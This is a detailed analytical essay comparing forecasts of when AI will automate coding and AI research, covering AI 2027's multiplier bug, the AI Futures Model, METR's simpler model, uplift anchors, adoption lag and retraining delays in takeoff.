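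Adding adoption as another gap in the table would not work well either. The simulation measures gaps in units of AI progress, so they pass more quickly as the multiplier rises. But if a team needs three calendar months to reorganise its work, a higher multiplier shortens that delay only if AI does part of the reorganising.

### The interpolation error

In December 2025, AI 2027 disclosed a mistake in how the simulation raised the multiplier between its starting value and its value at the SC. Let m₀ be the starting value, m₁ the value at the SC, and f the share of the gap that AI has crossed. The forecasters meant the part above 1 to grow exponentially:

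intended multiplier = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ( (m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1) )^f

The code applied the exponential to the whole multiplier instead:

multiplier in the code = m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^f

In one example, the speedup multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder (SC) milestone, the intended formula gives 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The two formulas agree at the start and end, which may be why the error was easy to miss. The error made the median SC date about nine months too early.

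With the intended formula, the multiplier doesn't reach 3.06 until AI has crossed about 70% of the gap. The simulated company was therefore getting a speedup at the halfway point that should have required much better systems. An adoption lag has the opposite effect, since it leaves a company with the speedup of earlier systems. The bug and the missing lag both made the forecast too fast over the same stretch. Nine months is a large effect for a change that leaves both endpoints alone, so the SC date depends heavily on what AI contributes before there is an SC.

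### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The *Takeoff Forecast* has three milestones after the SC. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments, again 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the best researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

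For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need with no AI help and no growth in compute. They then divide that time by a multiplier that rises from the value for one milestone to the value for the next.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone, humans only | Time to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 0.3 years |
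| SAR | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| ASI | 2,000 | | |

If a step would take humans T years and the multiplier rises exponentially from a to b as AI crosses the gap, the calendar time is:

T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the step from SIAR to ASI, the formula gives 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln 8, or about 0.16 years, the same as the simulated median. It gives 0.3 years for the step from SAR to SIAR. For the step from SC to SAR it gives 0.4 years, slightly more than in the simulation, which includes the chance that the first SC is already an SAR. At these speedups, more than a century of human research takes about a year. The median date for ASI is April 2028, but the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

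The multiplier of 5 for an SC, which assumes that coding becomes about 100 times faster, combines guesses about several effects. The largest is a factor of 1.5 to 3 from moving compute between teams. A company today might give its most important team 20% of its chips. Giving that team all of them would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment is ready almost immediately, so the team might go five times as fast. It then becomes worth concentrating the chips on one project at a time. Smaller experiments contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, as does reducing waste through better debugging and early stopping. More elaborate experiments contribute 1.1 to 1.5. Copies of the SC share the same blind spots, which imposes a penalty of up to 20%. Together these effects give 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, which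 Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5 and describe as "just a guess". The *Timelines Forecast* uses 5.5 and 8.5 for the same milestone.

These gains come mostly from changes in how the company does research. The company has to take chips away from the other teams, redesign experiments to be smaller and decide when an agent may stop a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland begin their description of the speedup with the condition that an SC "existed and were integrated into this process". The definition of an SC requires only that it exist, because it concerns the number and speed of agents that the company could run. In the simulation, the multiplier is 5 from the day the company reaches the milestone, so integration has to be complete that same day.

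The later multipliers rest on the same assumption. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried multiplying guessed factors for the SAR as well, but the result was 417, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25 because two survey-based estimates came out at 26 and 24. One of these starts from a survey that asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies how fast overall AI progress would be if each of their colleagues had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get software progress alone, then multiplied it by 2.5 because every SAR is as good as the best researcher. The copies in the question are already at work, so the answers don't include the time needed to get them working. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated the figures of 250 and 2,000 from 25, using a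 survey of how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher.

The definition of the multiplier removes another delay, the time a company takes to adjust to new AIs. It compares a company's progress with that of an imaginary company without AI assistance, and if the comparison involves new human researchers, they get time "to adapt to the company and AIs". This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of AI, but the resulting multiplier describes a company that has finished adjusting. The simulation applies that multiplier to a company that would reach a new milestone every few months, so a four-month lag would be as long as the interval between an SC and an SAR.

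### Amdahl's law and the meaning of a milestone

Some critics think the multipliers are too high even for a company that has fully adjusted, because under Amdahl's law a task that takes 10% of researchers' time and gets no faster would limit the speedup to tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland respond that AI can also improve the quality of research. If AI chose much better experiments, progress could more than double even if implementing them took half of researchers' time and got no faster.

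Steve Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, thinks this response oversimplifies research. It works if progress is the product of two factors, because a large gain in one can compensate for the other. But building a frontier model also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and better experiments do not make up for slow work on all of these. In the discussion under the post, he imagines 200 activities, ten of which get no real help from AI. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can become at most 100 times as fast, far short of 2,000.

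The reply, which one of the AI 2027 forecasters endorsed, is that the milestone definitions rule this case out. An SAR has to do the entire job of the best human researcher, so an AI that is no use for ten necessary activities isn't an SAR. If it does every part of the job 30 times as fast, no part stays at human speed. A shortage of compute for experiments could still hold it back, but that is a separate objection, and Kokotajlo and Lifland try to account for it. Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones. His remaining objection was that the unaided time from SC to SAR might be much longer than 1.5 to 10 years, or that the multiplier for an SC might need to be smaller than 5.

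The reply succeeds, but it makes the milestones harder to reach, because AI must be able to do even the tasks it finds most difficult before a milestone arrives. The objection then applies to the dates rather than the multipliers. The reply also doesn't address adoption. An SAR can by definition do every part of the job, but the company may not have handed the job over.

Newman had argued that complex projects take longer than people expect, even when they try to allow for this. One comment in the same discussion, apparently his, gives the example of a possible delay between when models become superhuman at every part of AI development and when they are "fully adopted across the organization", though it adds that this delay might not matter inside a frontier lab. The replies from the AI 2027 side addressed the general point but not the example. One accepted the point as a reasonable critique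 and granted that the forecasters probably have a bias to correct for. Another gave it little weight, because its writer had expected artificial general intelligence around 2060 only three years earlier and had since moved to about 2031. Adding more time for unexpected difficulties would have made that earlier forecast worse.

### The shape of the time horizon curve

A computational physicist who worked through the simulation code objected to how the timelines model extrapolates. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

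4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. Even an AI that could handle only tasks of a few nanoseconds today would become a superhuman coder within that time. The physicist also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. Both matched past horizons about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

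Lifland answers in AI 2027 that the chance of superexponential growth should depend on the horizon, so someone who starts the model from a far shorter horizon should also lower the chance that such growth has begun. His May 2025 revision makes superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons and adds uncertainty about how quickly the doublings shorten. This addresses the nanosecond example but doesn't provide evidence for the curve. The choice of curve matters less in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, where the horizon has to grow less.

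The physicist also ran the formula for the multiplier backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI research went at about 0.6 times the speed of research without AI, and that progress had since become about two thirds faster, which contradicted Jurkovic's own guess of 3% to 30%. The problem came from the formula that AI 2027 later identified as a bug. The correction removes it, because the intended formula never falls below 1, however far back one runs it.

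Another objection concerned the release gap. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that the gap seemed to be shrinking, and that this was a reason to expect faster growth in horizons. But if companies used to hold models back for seven months and now release them after one, public scores have been catching up with internal ones, so internal ability has grown more slowly than the public trend suggests. Lifland and Jurkovic later agreed that their argument was mistaken.

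Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding errors and agreed that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. The physicist declined, arguing that people should choose plans that work under very different timelines.

### FutureSearch's longer gaps

FutureSearch's forecasters helped write the *Timelines Forecast* and used the same method, but their median is 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, by Dan Schwarz, one of those forecasters, explains why. They roughly agree with Lifland and Jurkovic on when AI will saturate RE-Bench, but disagree about what happens after that.

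FutureSearch differs most from Lifland and Jurkovic on working without feedback, for which it adds about 14 months to the average of their estimates. AI systems learn well when a test can tell them whether they have succeeded, and FutureSearch doubts that this will carry over to vague goals. It adds about 8 months for large codebases, because changing 20,000 lines may be a different kind of problem from changing a few hundred. It adds 7 months because it expects the cost of a given amount of AI output to fall about 10 times a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic rely on a trend of about 50 times. It adds another 10 months for unforeseen difficulties. The main one Schwarz suggests is coordination, since a team of agents has to agree on an approach, divide up the work and put the results together.

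Lifland reviewed Schwarz's post and gives his side of the argument in the appendix to the AI 2027 forecast. He expects that an AI that can carry out month-long projects will already have learned to cope with poor feedback, since long projects involve a lot of it. But he also says that progress on easily checked tasks has repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work has been smaller than he expected. For this reason, his interval for the feedback gap extends to 45 months, and he and Schwarz disagree less than one would expect from their medians.

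One of Schwarz's reasons fits poorly with the model that both sides use. If a software task takes a person six months, he finds it hard to imagine that developing an AI to do it could take much less than six months, because people may need that long to produce training examples or check the results. This is a minimum in calendar time, but the simulation includes it in an 18.3-month gap at the 2024 rate of progress and shortens that gap as the multiplier rises. If Schwarz is right about the cause of the delay, FutureSearch's own dates may be too early.

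## Speedups computed from the share of work automated: the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model*. It calculates how much AI speeds up research, whereas the group's earlier forecast guessed a speedup for each milestone. Like Davidson's framework, the model starts from the share of tasks that AI can do. Two months later, Kwa wrote a much smaller model of the same kind for METR. He disagreed with the AI Futures Project mainly about which evidence should determine the forecast dates, and the group has since moved closer to his view.

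### From effective compute to research speed

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, but most of them belong to a single loop. It begins with effective compute, written E here. A logistic curve turns E into the share of coding tasks that AI can do:

share automated = 105% / (1 + e^(−k × (log E − log E₀))), but never more than 100%

E₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do about half the tasks, and k sets how steep the curve is. Because the curve levels off at 105%, AI reaches full automation at a finite level of effective compute. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic.

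The model then adds up the labour on each task:

labour on a task = human labour + AI efficiency × compute assigned to the task

AI efficiency on a task is zero until E is high enough to automate it, then grows as a power of E. At every moment, the model divides people and compute optimally between tasks. It combines the tasks using the CES formula with an elasticity of one third, so extra work on one task only slightly offsets a shortage on another. If AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited, automating a share x of coding multiplies total coding labour by 1/(1 − x)^1.5.

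The result is a parallel uplift. The model takes roughly its square root to get the serial uplift, so having four times as many engineers is worth about as much as having the same engineers work twice as fast. The table gives the most that each level of automation could contribute.

| Share of coding automated | Parallel coding uplift | Serial coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.7x |
| 80% | 11x | 3.3x |
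| 90% | 32x | 5.6x |
| 99% | 1,000x | 32x |

Another CES formula combines serial coding labour with the compute available for experiments. Its elasticity is about 0.87, close to Cobb-Douglas but low enough to put a ceiling on what coding can contribute. The forecasters are very unsure where the ceiling is, and their 90% interval for the research speedup from infinite coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

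The output of this formula is the rate at which the company gets through experiments. Multiplying it by the quality of the company's research judgement gives research effort, which improves software efficiency S:

change in S per year = S^(1−β) × research effort

A higher β means that the difficulty of finding further gains rises faster. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop repeats. With median inputs for late 2025, AI helped as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. That is a serial coding uplift of about 1.3x, and it made software research only about 1.1 times as fast.

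### Research taste

The model treats research taste, the judgement needed to set directions, choose experiments and learn from them, as a separate skill from coding. An experiment chosen by a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste is worth 3.7 times as much as one chosen by the median researcher. AI's taste, measured in standard deviations of human ability, improves steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. The model replaces each researcher with AI as soon as the AI has better taste. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, then quickly once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

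Taste largely determines how fast takeoff goes after coding is automated. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take b times as long as the one before, where:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median values, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, give a b of 1.2, so successive doublings get slower. In 38% of simulations, b is below 1, which means research can keep accelerating through better taste alone. AI 2027's takeoff model had a b of about 0.7. Takeoff can still be fast when b is above 1, because compute keeps growing and coding automation also helps. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 43% chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within three years. He raises this to 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research,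 chip production and the wider economy.

### Why full coding automation moved back

With Lifland's median inputs, the AI Futures Model reaches a superhuman coder in December 2031. The time horizon method from AI 2027 gives January 2027 if horizons grow superexponentially and September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new date is therefore three to five years later, and the AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

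- AI speeds up research less before it becomes a superhuman coder (about 2 years).
- The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly (about 1 year).
- Software progress needs compute for experiments as well as labour (about 1 year).
- Updated inputs, mostly for the time horizon trend, are less favourable (about 1 year).

The largest change has two causes. The old model did not account properly for diminishing returns, so a company with a permanent twofold speedup would have improved its software twice as fast forever. It also overestimated the speedup from AI systems on the way to a superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from the interpolation bug, and the rest came from a more optimistic choice of curve.

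With these revisions, an adoption lag matters less before full coding automation, because earlier AI systems give researchers less help that could be delayed. The lag could matter more afterwards, when AI contributes most of the research effort.

### How much adoption the Automated Coder milestone includes

The AI Futures Project also changed its headline milestone from AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC), which depends only on the agents a company could run, to the Automated Coder (AC), which has a lower bar for efficiency. Under the original definition of the AC, a company using at most 5% of its compute for AI coders could remove all its human coders and still go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead sets the milestone at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using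 AI for software engineering.

A company probably could not make that choice before it had put the AI to use. Suppose it has a very good coding model that nobody has connected to its codebase. Giving up the model would not slow its coding today, but laying off its engineers would stop all coding, so it would keep the engineers. If the definition describes the company's actual situation on the day AC is reached, the date of AC already includes most of the adoption lag in coding.

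But the choice could also be between a future in which the company never uses AI for coding and one in which it has no software engineers but has time to reorganise around AI. A company that understood what the model could do might prefer the future with AI as soon as the model existed, so on this reading, reaching AC requires hardly any adoption.

The simulation supports the reading in which AC requires little adoption. It places AC at the level of effective compute where AI alone can do the full range of coding tasks, so that a company would rather hire only AIs than only humans. Someone who combines the model's date for AC with the layoff test's definition of it may therefore wrongly conclude that the company has finished adopting AI by that date. The model only calculates when the AI is good enough. Even passing the layoff test wouldn't show that the company trusts AI to choose its experiments.

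The arrival date for AC includes the time it takes for AI to become affordable. A reader suggested that an AC might arrive in 2031 but be too expensive to deploy until 2035. AI Futures replied that AC would then arrive in 2035, because its definition includes efficiency, and that 2031 would bring only a very expensive system with the same abilities.

The definition of a later milestone, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), explicitly mentions preparation. TED-AI must be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the US given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. As with Davidson's "readily", the preparation comes after the milestone date.

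### METR's simpler model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model very complex and too dependent on time horizons. He pointed out that a single parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has 8 parameters and does not use the time horizon at all. It consists of three equations:

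R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

change in S per year = R × S^(1−β)

f = logistic( v × (log(C × S) − log E_half) )

R is research output, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and S is software efficiency. AI does a share f of AI R&D tasks, and f reaches one half when effective compute, C × S, equals E_half. The parameter v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

The L/(1 − f) term is Amdahl's law. Kwa assumes that AI does the tasks it can automate so fast that they never slow research, so automating 99% of tasks has the same effect as having 100 times as many researchers. The exponent α then reduces this gain. Under Kwa's ranges, α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so 99% automation multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5, before counting any growth in compute.

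Kwa chose several assumptions because they are conservative. Extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and time horizons do not grow superexponentially. But he combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, so more of either always helps, which makes progress faster than in the AI Futures Model. He also does not model research taste as a separate skill, so the model forecasts when AI will automate research but not how quickly AI will then reach superintelligence.

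The inputs are mostly educated guesses. In January 2026, the share of work automated (f) was between 25% and 50%, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. In the median simulation, automation passes 99% in 2032.

A rough calculation that leaves out feedback from AI to research gives a date close to this one. With f at 37.5% and v in the middle of its range, 99% automation requires about two million times the effective compute of January 2026. If effective compute kept growing at that month's rate of 13-fold a year, it would reach this level in 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. The full model's later date suggests that faster research from automation does not quite offset the slower growth of compute and the rising difficulty of improving software.

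By 2035, most of Kwa's simulations have 300 to 3,000 times the research output of early 2026. He concludes that any reasonable model will have superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In his sensitivity analysis, dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. His conclusion seems too strong, because the analysis varies only factors already in the model. Lifland found the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 implausibly high, and Kwa replied that his overall view is more uncertain than the model's output.

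### Calibrating on uplift or on time horizon

Kwa had argued that even rough estimates of uplift would give much narrower ranges than time horizons do. Lifland doubted this, and the two debated it in the comments after the model came out.

Kwa argued that the uplift AI had already provided was evidence against the slowest forecasts, such as an AC in 2049. If AI at the start of 2026 was worth having 1.6 times as many engineers, a figure he took from the AI Futures Model's website, then by Amdahl's law it had automated 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%, of the work. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, then the log-odds of automation (the logarithm of the ratio of automated to unautomated work) rose by at least 0.876 in a year. He calculated that the same slope would lead to 95% automation of AI R&D by the time AI had a time horizon of 14 years, whereas Lifland's median requirement for AC was a horizon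 of 125 years.

Lifland answered that they had very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, and that the logistic curve might be the wrong shape. He was more open to the idea that uplift could give ranges as narrow as those from time horizons, or slightly narrower. He and Kwa agreed that uplift might plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026.

A correction during the exchange established that the figure on the website should have been 1.8, not 1.6. That raises the automated share to 44% and the yearly rise in log-odds to 1.16. If the log-odds kept rising at that rate, 95% automation would come 2.7 years after the start of 2026, compared with 3.9 years using the original figure. This shows why Lifland was cautious, since a change of 0.2 in a number nobody had measured well moves the date by more than a year. Kwa is still right that some observed uplift makes a date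 in the late 2040s hard to defend, because both versions of the calculation reach 95% automation long before then.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Six months later, the AI Futures Project adopted uplift as its preferred evidence. Its August 2026 update uses three methods, which it calls anchors, to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires. Each forecaster gives each anchor a weight, and the model mixes the results.

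The model's original anchor is the time horizon. It converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute and extends it to the horizon a forecaster thinks AC requires. It is unclear how long that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had already asked in December whether a month was enough or whether an AC would need 100 years. The forecast depends as much on the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's inputs at the time, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved the forecast for AC from 2029 to 2034.

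The August update also fixed an error in how the model converts the trend, which had made the forecast too fast. The old version assumed that humans had made recent progress without AI help. But AI had begun to speed up research noticeably, so effective compute had grown faster than the model assumed, and each gain in the time horizon had taken more effective compute than it estimated.

The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relation and guess how much the leading developer would earn when it has just reached AC. Of the three anchors, revenue depends most on adoption, in this case by customers. A reader objected that revenue could keep rising through wider adoption and financing deals while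 capability stood still. Customers may also adopt AI much later than AI companies' own engineers do, in which case revenue would lag behind what is happening inside the companies.

The coding uplift anchor uses estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies now and how fast this speedup is growing. The model calculates what level of uplift corresponds to AC, so the forecasters do not have to guess it. They give this anchor the most weight, even though uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo's forecast page lists this anchor with a weight of 49.9% and a median AC date of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

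All three anchors give similar dates for AC, which Kokotajlo considers a reason for somewhat more confidence. He also notes that events have moved at about 75% of the pace in AI 2027, which would put AC in mid-2027. The agreement between the anchors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share one model of how compute grows and how AI speeds up research, and the same people chose the inputs for all of them. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

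### The three-parameter uplift model

The simplified model needs only the coding uplift today, its growth rate and the uplift at AC. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the part above 1 is what AI adds. If the current uplift is u, the uplift at AC is A and the doubling time is d, then:

time until AC = d × log₂( (A − 1) / (u − 1) )

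Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today and 20x at AC, with uplift minus one doubling every 5 months. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, so AC is about 21 months away. Uplift would be 3x after 5 months, 5x after 10, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20. Counting from mid-August 2026, it would reach 20x in May 2028.

The 2x figure combines several kinds of evidence on how much AI helps engineers. For the doubling time, Kokotajlo starts from surveys of Anthropic employees, whose estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later estimate was for Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend in capabilities, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthens it to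 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt both think growth has been slower. If employees overestimate their uplift by a constant factor, the error affects the doubling time much less than the level of uplift.

The AI Futures Model implies an uplift of 32x at AC in the median case. Kokotajlo uses 20x because the model leaves out cases where a company might let AI do coding tasks even though it is less efficient than a human. With 32x, the simplified model would take about 25 months to reach AC. Even so, the uplift-anchored version of the full model has a median AC date of October 2027, which is earlier than the simplified model's date. In the full model, the doubling time gets shorter as AC approaches, because AI automates the last coding tasks and speeds up research.

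A reader questioned whether any level of uplift shows that a company would be willing to fire its programmers. If an engineer with AI is 30 times as productive but AI without an engineer produces nothing, the company still needs the engineer. One reply in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post was that AI is gradually taking on more of the coding until it can do all of it, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how close it is to that point. The reader was not fully convinced, because a programmer who plans a component and asks AI to write it is using AI differently from a manager who only asks for a result. The reader suggested looking at whether people with no coding experience can ship software, and thought AC could come well before or long after uplift reaches 32x.

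The objection is sound, and the AI Futures Model's own mathematics supports it. Its CES formula gives zero output if any share of the tasks gets no labour, so AI that can do 99% of coding produces nothing on its own. The model gets from high uplift to AC because its automation curve has a ceiling of 105%. With that ceiling, the step from 99% to 100% is only about 6% of the logarithmic distance from half to full automation. A ceiling of 101% with the same steepness would make the whole distance about 50% longer, and with a ceiling of 100%, as in Kwa's model, AI never reaches full automation. Kwa calls the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary". Uplift data from before AC can't determine the right ceiling, because they contain little information about the last few tasks.

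Between December 2025 and the first update of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. Since August, the AI Futures Project has published another update with shorter timelines, after a report by METR from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the shift toward shorter timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project.

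### Where adoption could enter

Neither the AI Futures Model nor Kwa's model has a parameter for adoption lag. In both, the share of work that AI does depends only on current effective compute. If effective compute did not change for a year, the share would not change either, although engineers at a real company would keep learning what to delegate. Kwa introduces this share, f, as the fraction of "automatable" tasks but then defines it as the fraction of "automated" ones. The difference between the two is the work that AI could do but companies have not yet handed over.

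Kwa's v measures how easily better AI turns into more automation. A low v could roughly represent a company that is slow to change, but it delays automation until capability improves further, while slow adoption delays it by a period of time. One of the AI Futures Model's developers has said that a more detailed account of how engineers delegate work to AI and review it would probably be more accurate, but that the team did not have one ready in time.

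Both models still reflect some adoption delay through their inputs, because they start from a guess about how much AI helps engineers now. Suppose engineers take six months to get the full benefit of a new AI model. Today's uplift is then what the AI models of six months ago made possible, and a forecaster who matches it to today's effective compute unintentionally includes the lag.

However, this lag is a fixed amount of effective compute rather than a fixed amount of time. At Kwa's starting rate of 13-fold growth a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 in six months. If it later grows four times as fast on a logarithmic scale, it grows by the same factor in six weeks. The forecast would then imply, as a side effect, that engineers adapt to new models in six weeks. That may be right if AI does most of the work of integrating its successors, but it is too fast if people still have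 to change permissions, review procedures and teams.

The built-in lag also depends on the anchor. With coding uplift, both the starting level and the growth rate come from AI in use, so the lag carries through to AC. With the time horizon, only the starting level comes from AI in use, because the far end of the curve depends on what AI can do in tests. Part of the recent growth in uplift probably came from engineers learning to use the tools better, as Redwood Research thinks happened in early 2026. Extending the uplift trend assumes that such gains will continue at the same rate, even though they run out once a company has learned to make full use of its current models.

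The forecasters' adjustments outside the model do not fill the gap. In December, Lifland moved his median AC date from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of data. In August, the AI Futures Project added the training delay to the model by simulating the leading company's training run. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts with that update, also made takeoff from AC to TED-AI last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, because real AI research has more steps than the model includes, and some may have to happen one after another. This allowance could cover some adoption lag after AC, but it does not change the date of AC.

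The August update also clarified that all its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some of the forecasters had assumed this, while the supporting documents implied that they had adjusted for slowdowns. They give government intervention as an example of what they now exclude, but do not say whether they also exclude a company's slowness to reorganise its own work. If they do, their dates are for a company that adopts AI as fast as possible, and anyone who expects ordinary delays would have to add those to the dates.

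## The time needed to train the next model

The training delay affects even a company that puts every new AI to use on its first day. If its researchers find an algorithm that makes training twice as efficient, the company's existing AI systems don't improve, and research speeds up only after the next training run. Davidson's framework and the first version of the AI Futures Model left out this delay, so in both, a software improvement immediately raised effective compute and therefore the speed of research.

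### Why training limits the fastest takeoffs

A frontier training run takes about three months, according to *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson for Forethought, a group studying the transition to advanced AI. This delay matters little while software improves slowly, but matters more as research speeds up. In a simple example, a company needs 12 months of research before it can train its next model, each new model halves the research time for the one after it, and research stops during training. The table gives the length of each round in months.

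| Round | Research only | With three-month training runs | With training runs that also halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Total | 23 | 38 | 29 |

With three-month training runs, the first round takes 25% longer than it would without training, and the fifth takes five times as long as it would without training. No round can take less than three months, however fast the research becomes. If the runs instead get shorter at the same rate as the research, they add 25% to the length of every round, and the acceleration continues.

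Researchers keep working during a training run, so these numbers overstate the company's loss. But they work only as fast as the old model allows, and extra research doesn't give them the new model any sooner.

Training time matters for AI 2027's takeoff forecast because the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, takes about two months, less than one training run of the current length. The forecast can therefore hold only if training runs become much shorter or the company can greatly improve models it already has.

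When Davidson wrote his note in March 2025, companies released frontier models one to two years apart, so training took up a small part of that time. In August 2026, an AI Futures Project forecaster wrote in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they expected stronger models every few months. At that rate, either training already takes up much of the time between releases or many of the new models are older ones with further training.

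### Improvements that need no new model

Some software improvements help without a new training run because they change how a company uses a finished model. Forethought mentions better prompts, better use of tools, and programs such as Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT is an early example of scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work through a long task in many steps. More efficient inference, which makes a finished model cheaper to run, also helps immediately. One way to achieve it is quantization, which stores the numbers inside the model less precisely. Davidson tentatively adds fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which a company can do without repeating the whole run.

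These improvements speed up research in different ways. If quantization halves the cost of running a model, the company can run twice as many copies, but the copies are no smarter. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, this parallel gain of twice as many AI coders gives only about a 1.4x serial speedup. Better scaffolding can let a model finish longer tasks, although the model's own abilities presumably limit how long those tasks can be.

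How fast takeoff could be depends on how much progress can come from improvements that don't require retraining. Davidson leaves these improvements out of his calculations, but says that large gains from them could allow a very fast takeoff. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treat training time as one of two additional bottlenecks, along with the compute needed for experiments. They conclude that possible workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop.

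### Forethought's estimate of the slowdown

A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating software progress after AI has fully automated AI research, without needing more chips. Davidson asks whether retraining would prevent such an explosion and, if not, how much longer the explosion would take.

His first approach uses a standard growth model. Let N be the number of times software efficiency must double before software progress becomes twice as fast, and let d be the time a doubling takes at the initial pace. If N stays constant, the model reaches infinite efficiency after:

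time = N × d / ln 2

Real software would reach some other limit first, but the formula is useful for comparing scenarios. Davidson's rough estimate of N is 5, though N could be as low as 2 or above 10. If software efficiency initially doubles every month and N is 5, the formula gives 7.2 months.

Retraining adds a second step to each round, so doubling the overall pace requires doubling the speed of both steps. The first five doublings of efficiency make research twice as fast, and the company uses a sixth to shorten training. It uses the better algorithms to train an equally smart model with half the compute, rather than a smarter model with the same compute. This takes half the time if the work can run in parallel across the company's chips. Davidson warns that retraining could slow the explosion much more if the work can't run in parallel.

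N therefore rises from 5 to 6, and the explosion takes 20% longer, or 8.7 months in the example. In a very aggressive scenario with an N of 1, retraining raises N to 2 and doubles the time. Retraining slows the acceleration in both cases, but software progress that would have accelerated without retraining still accelerates.

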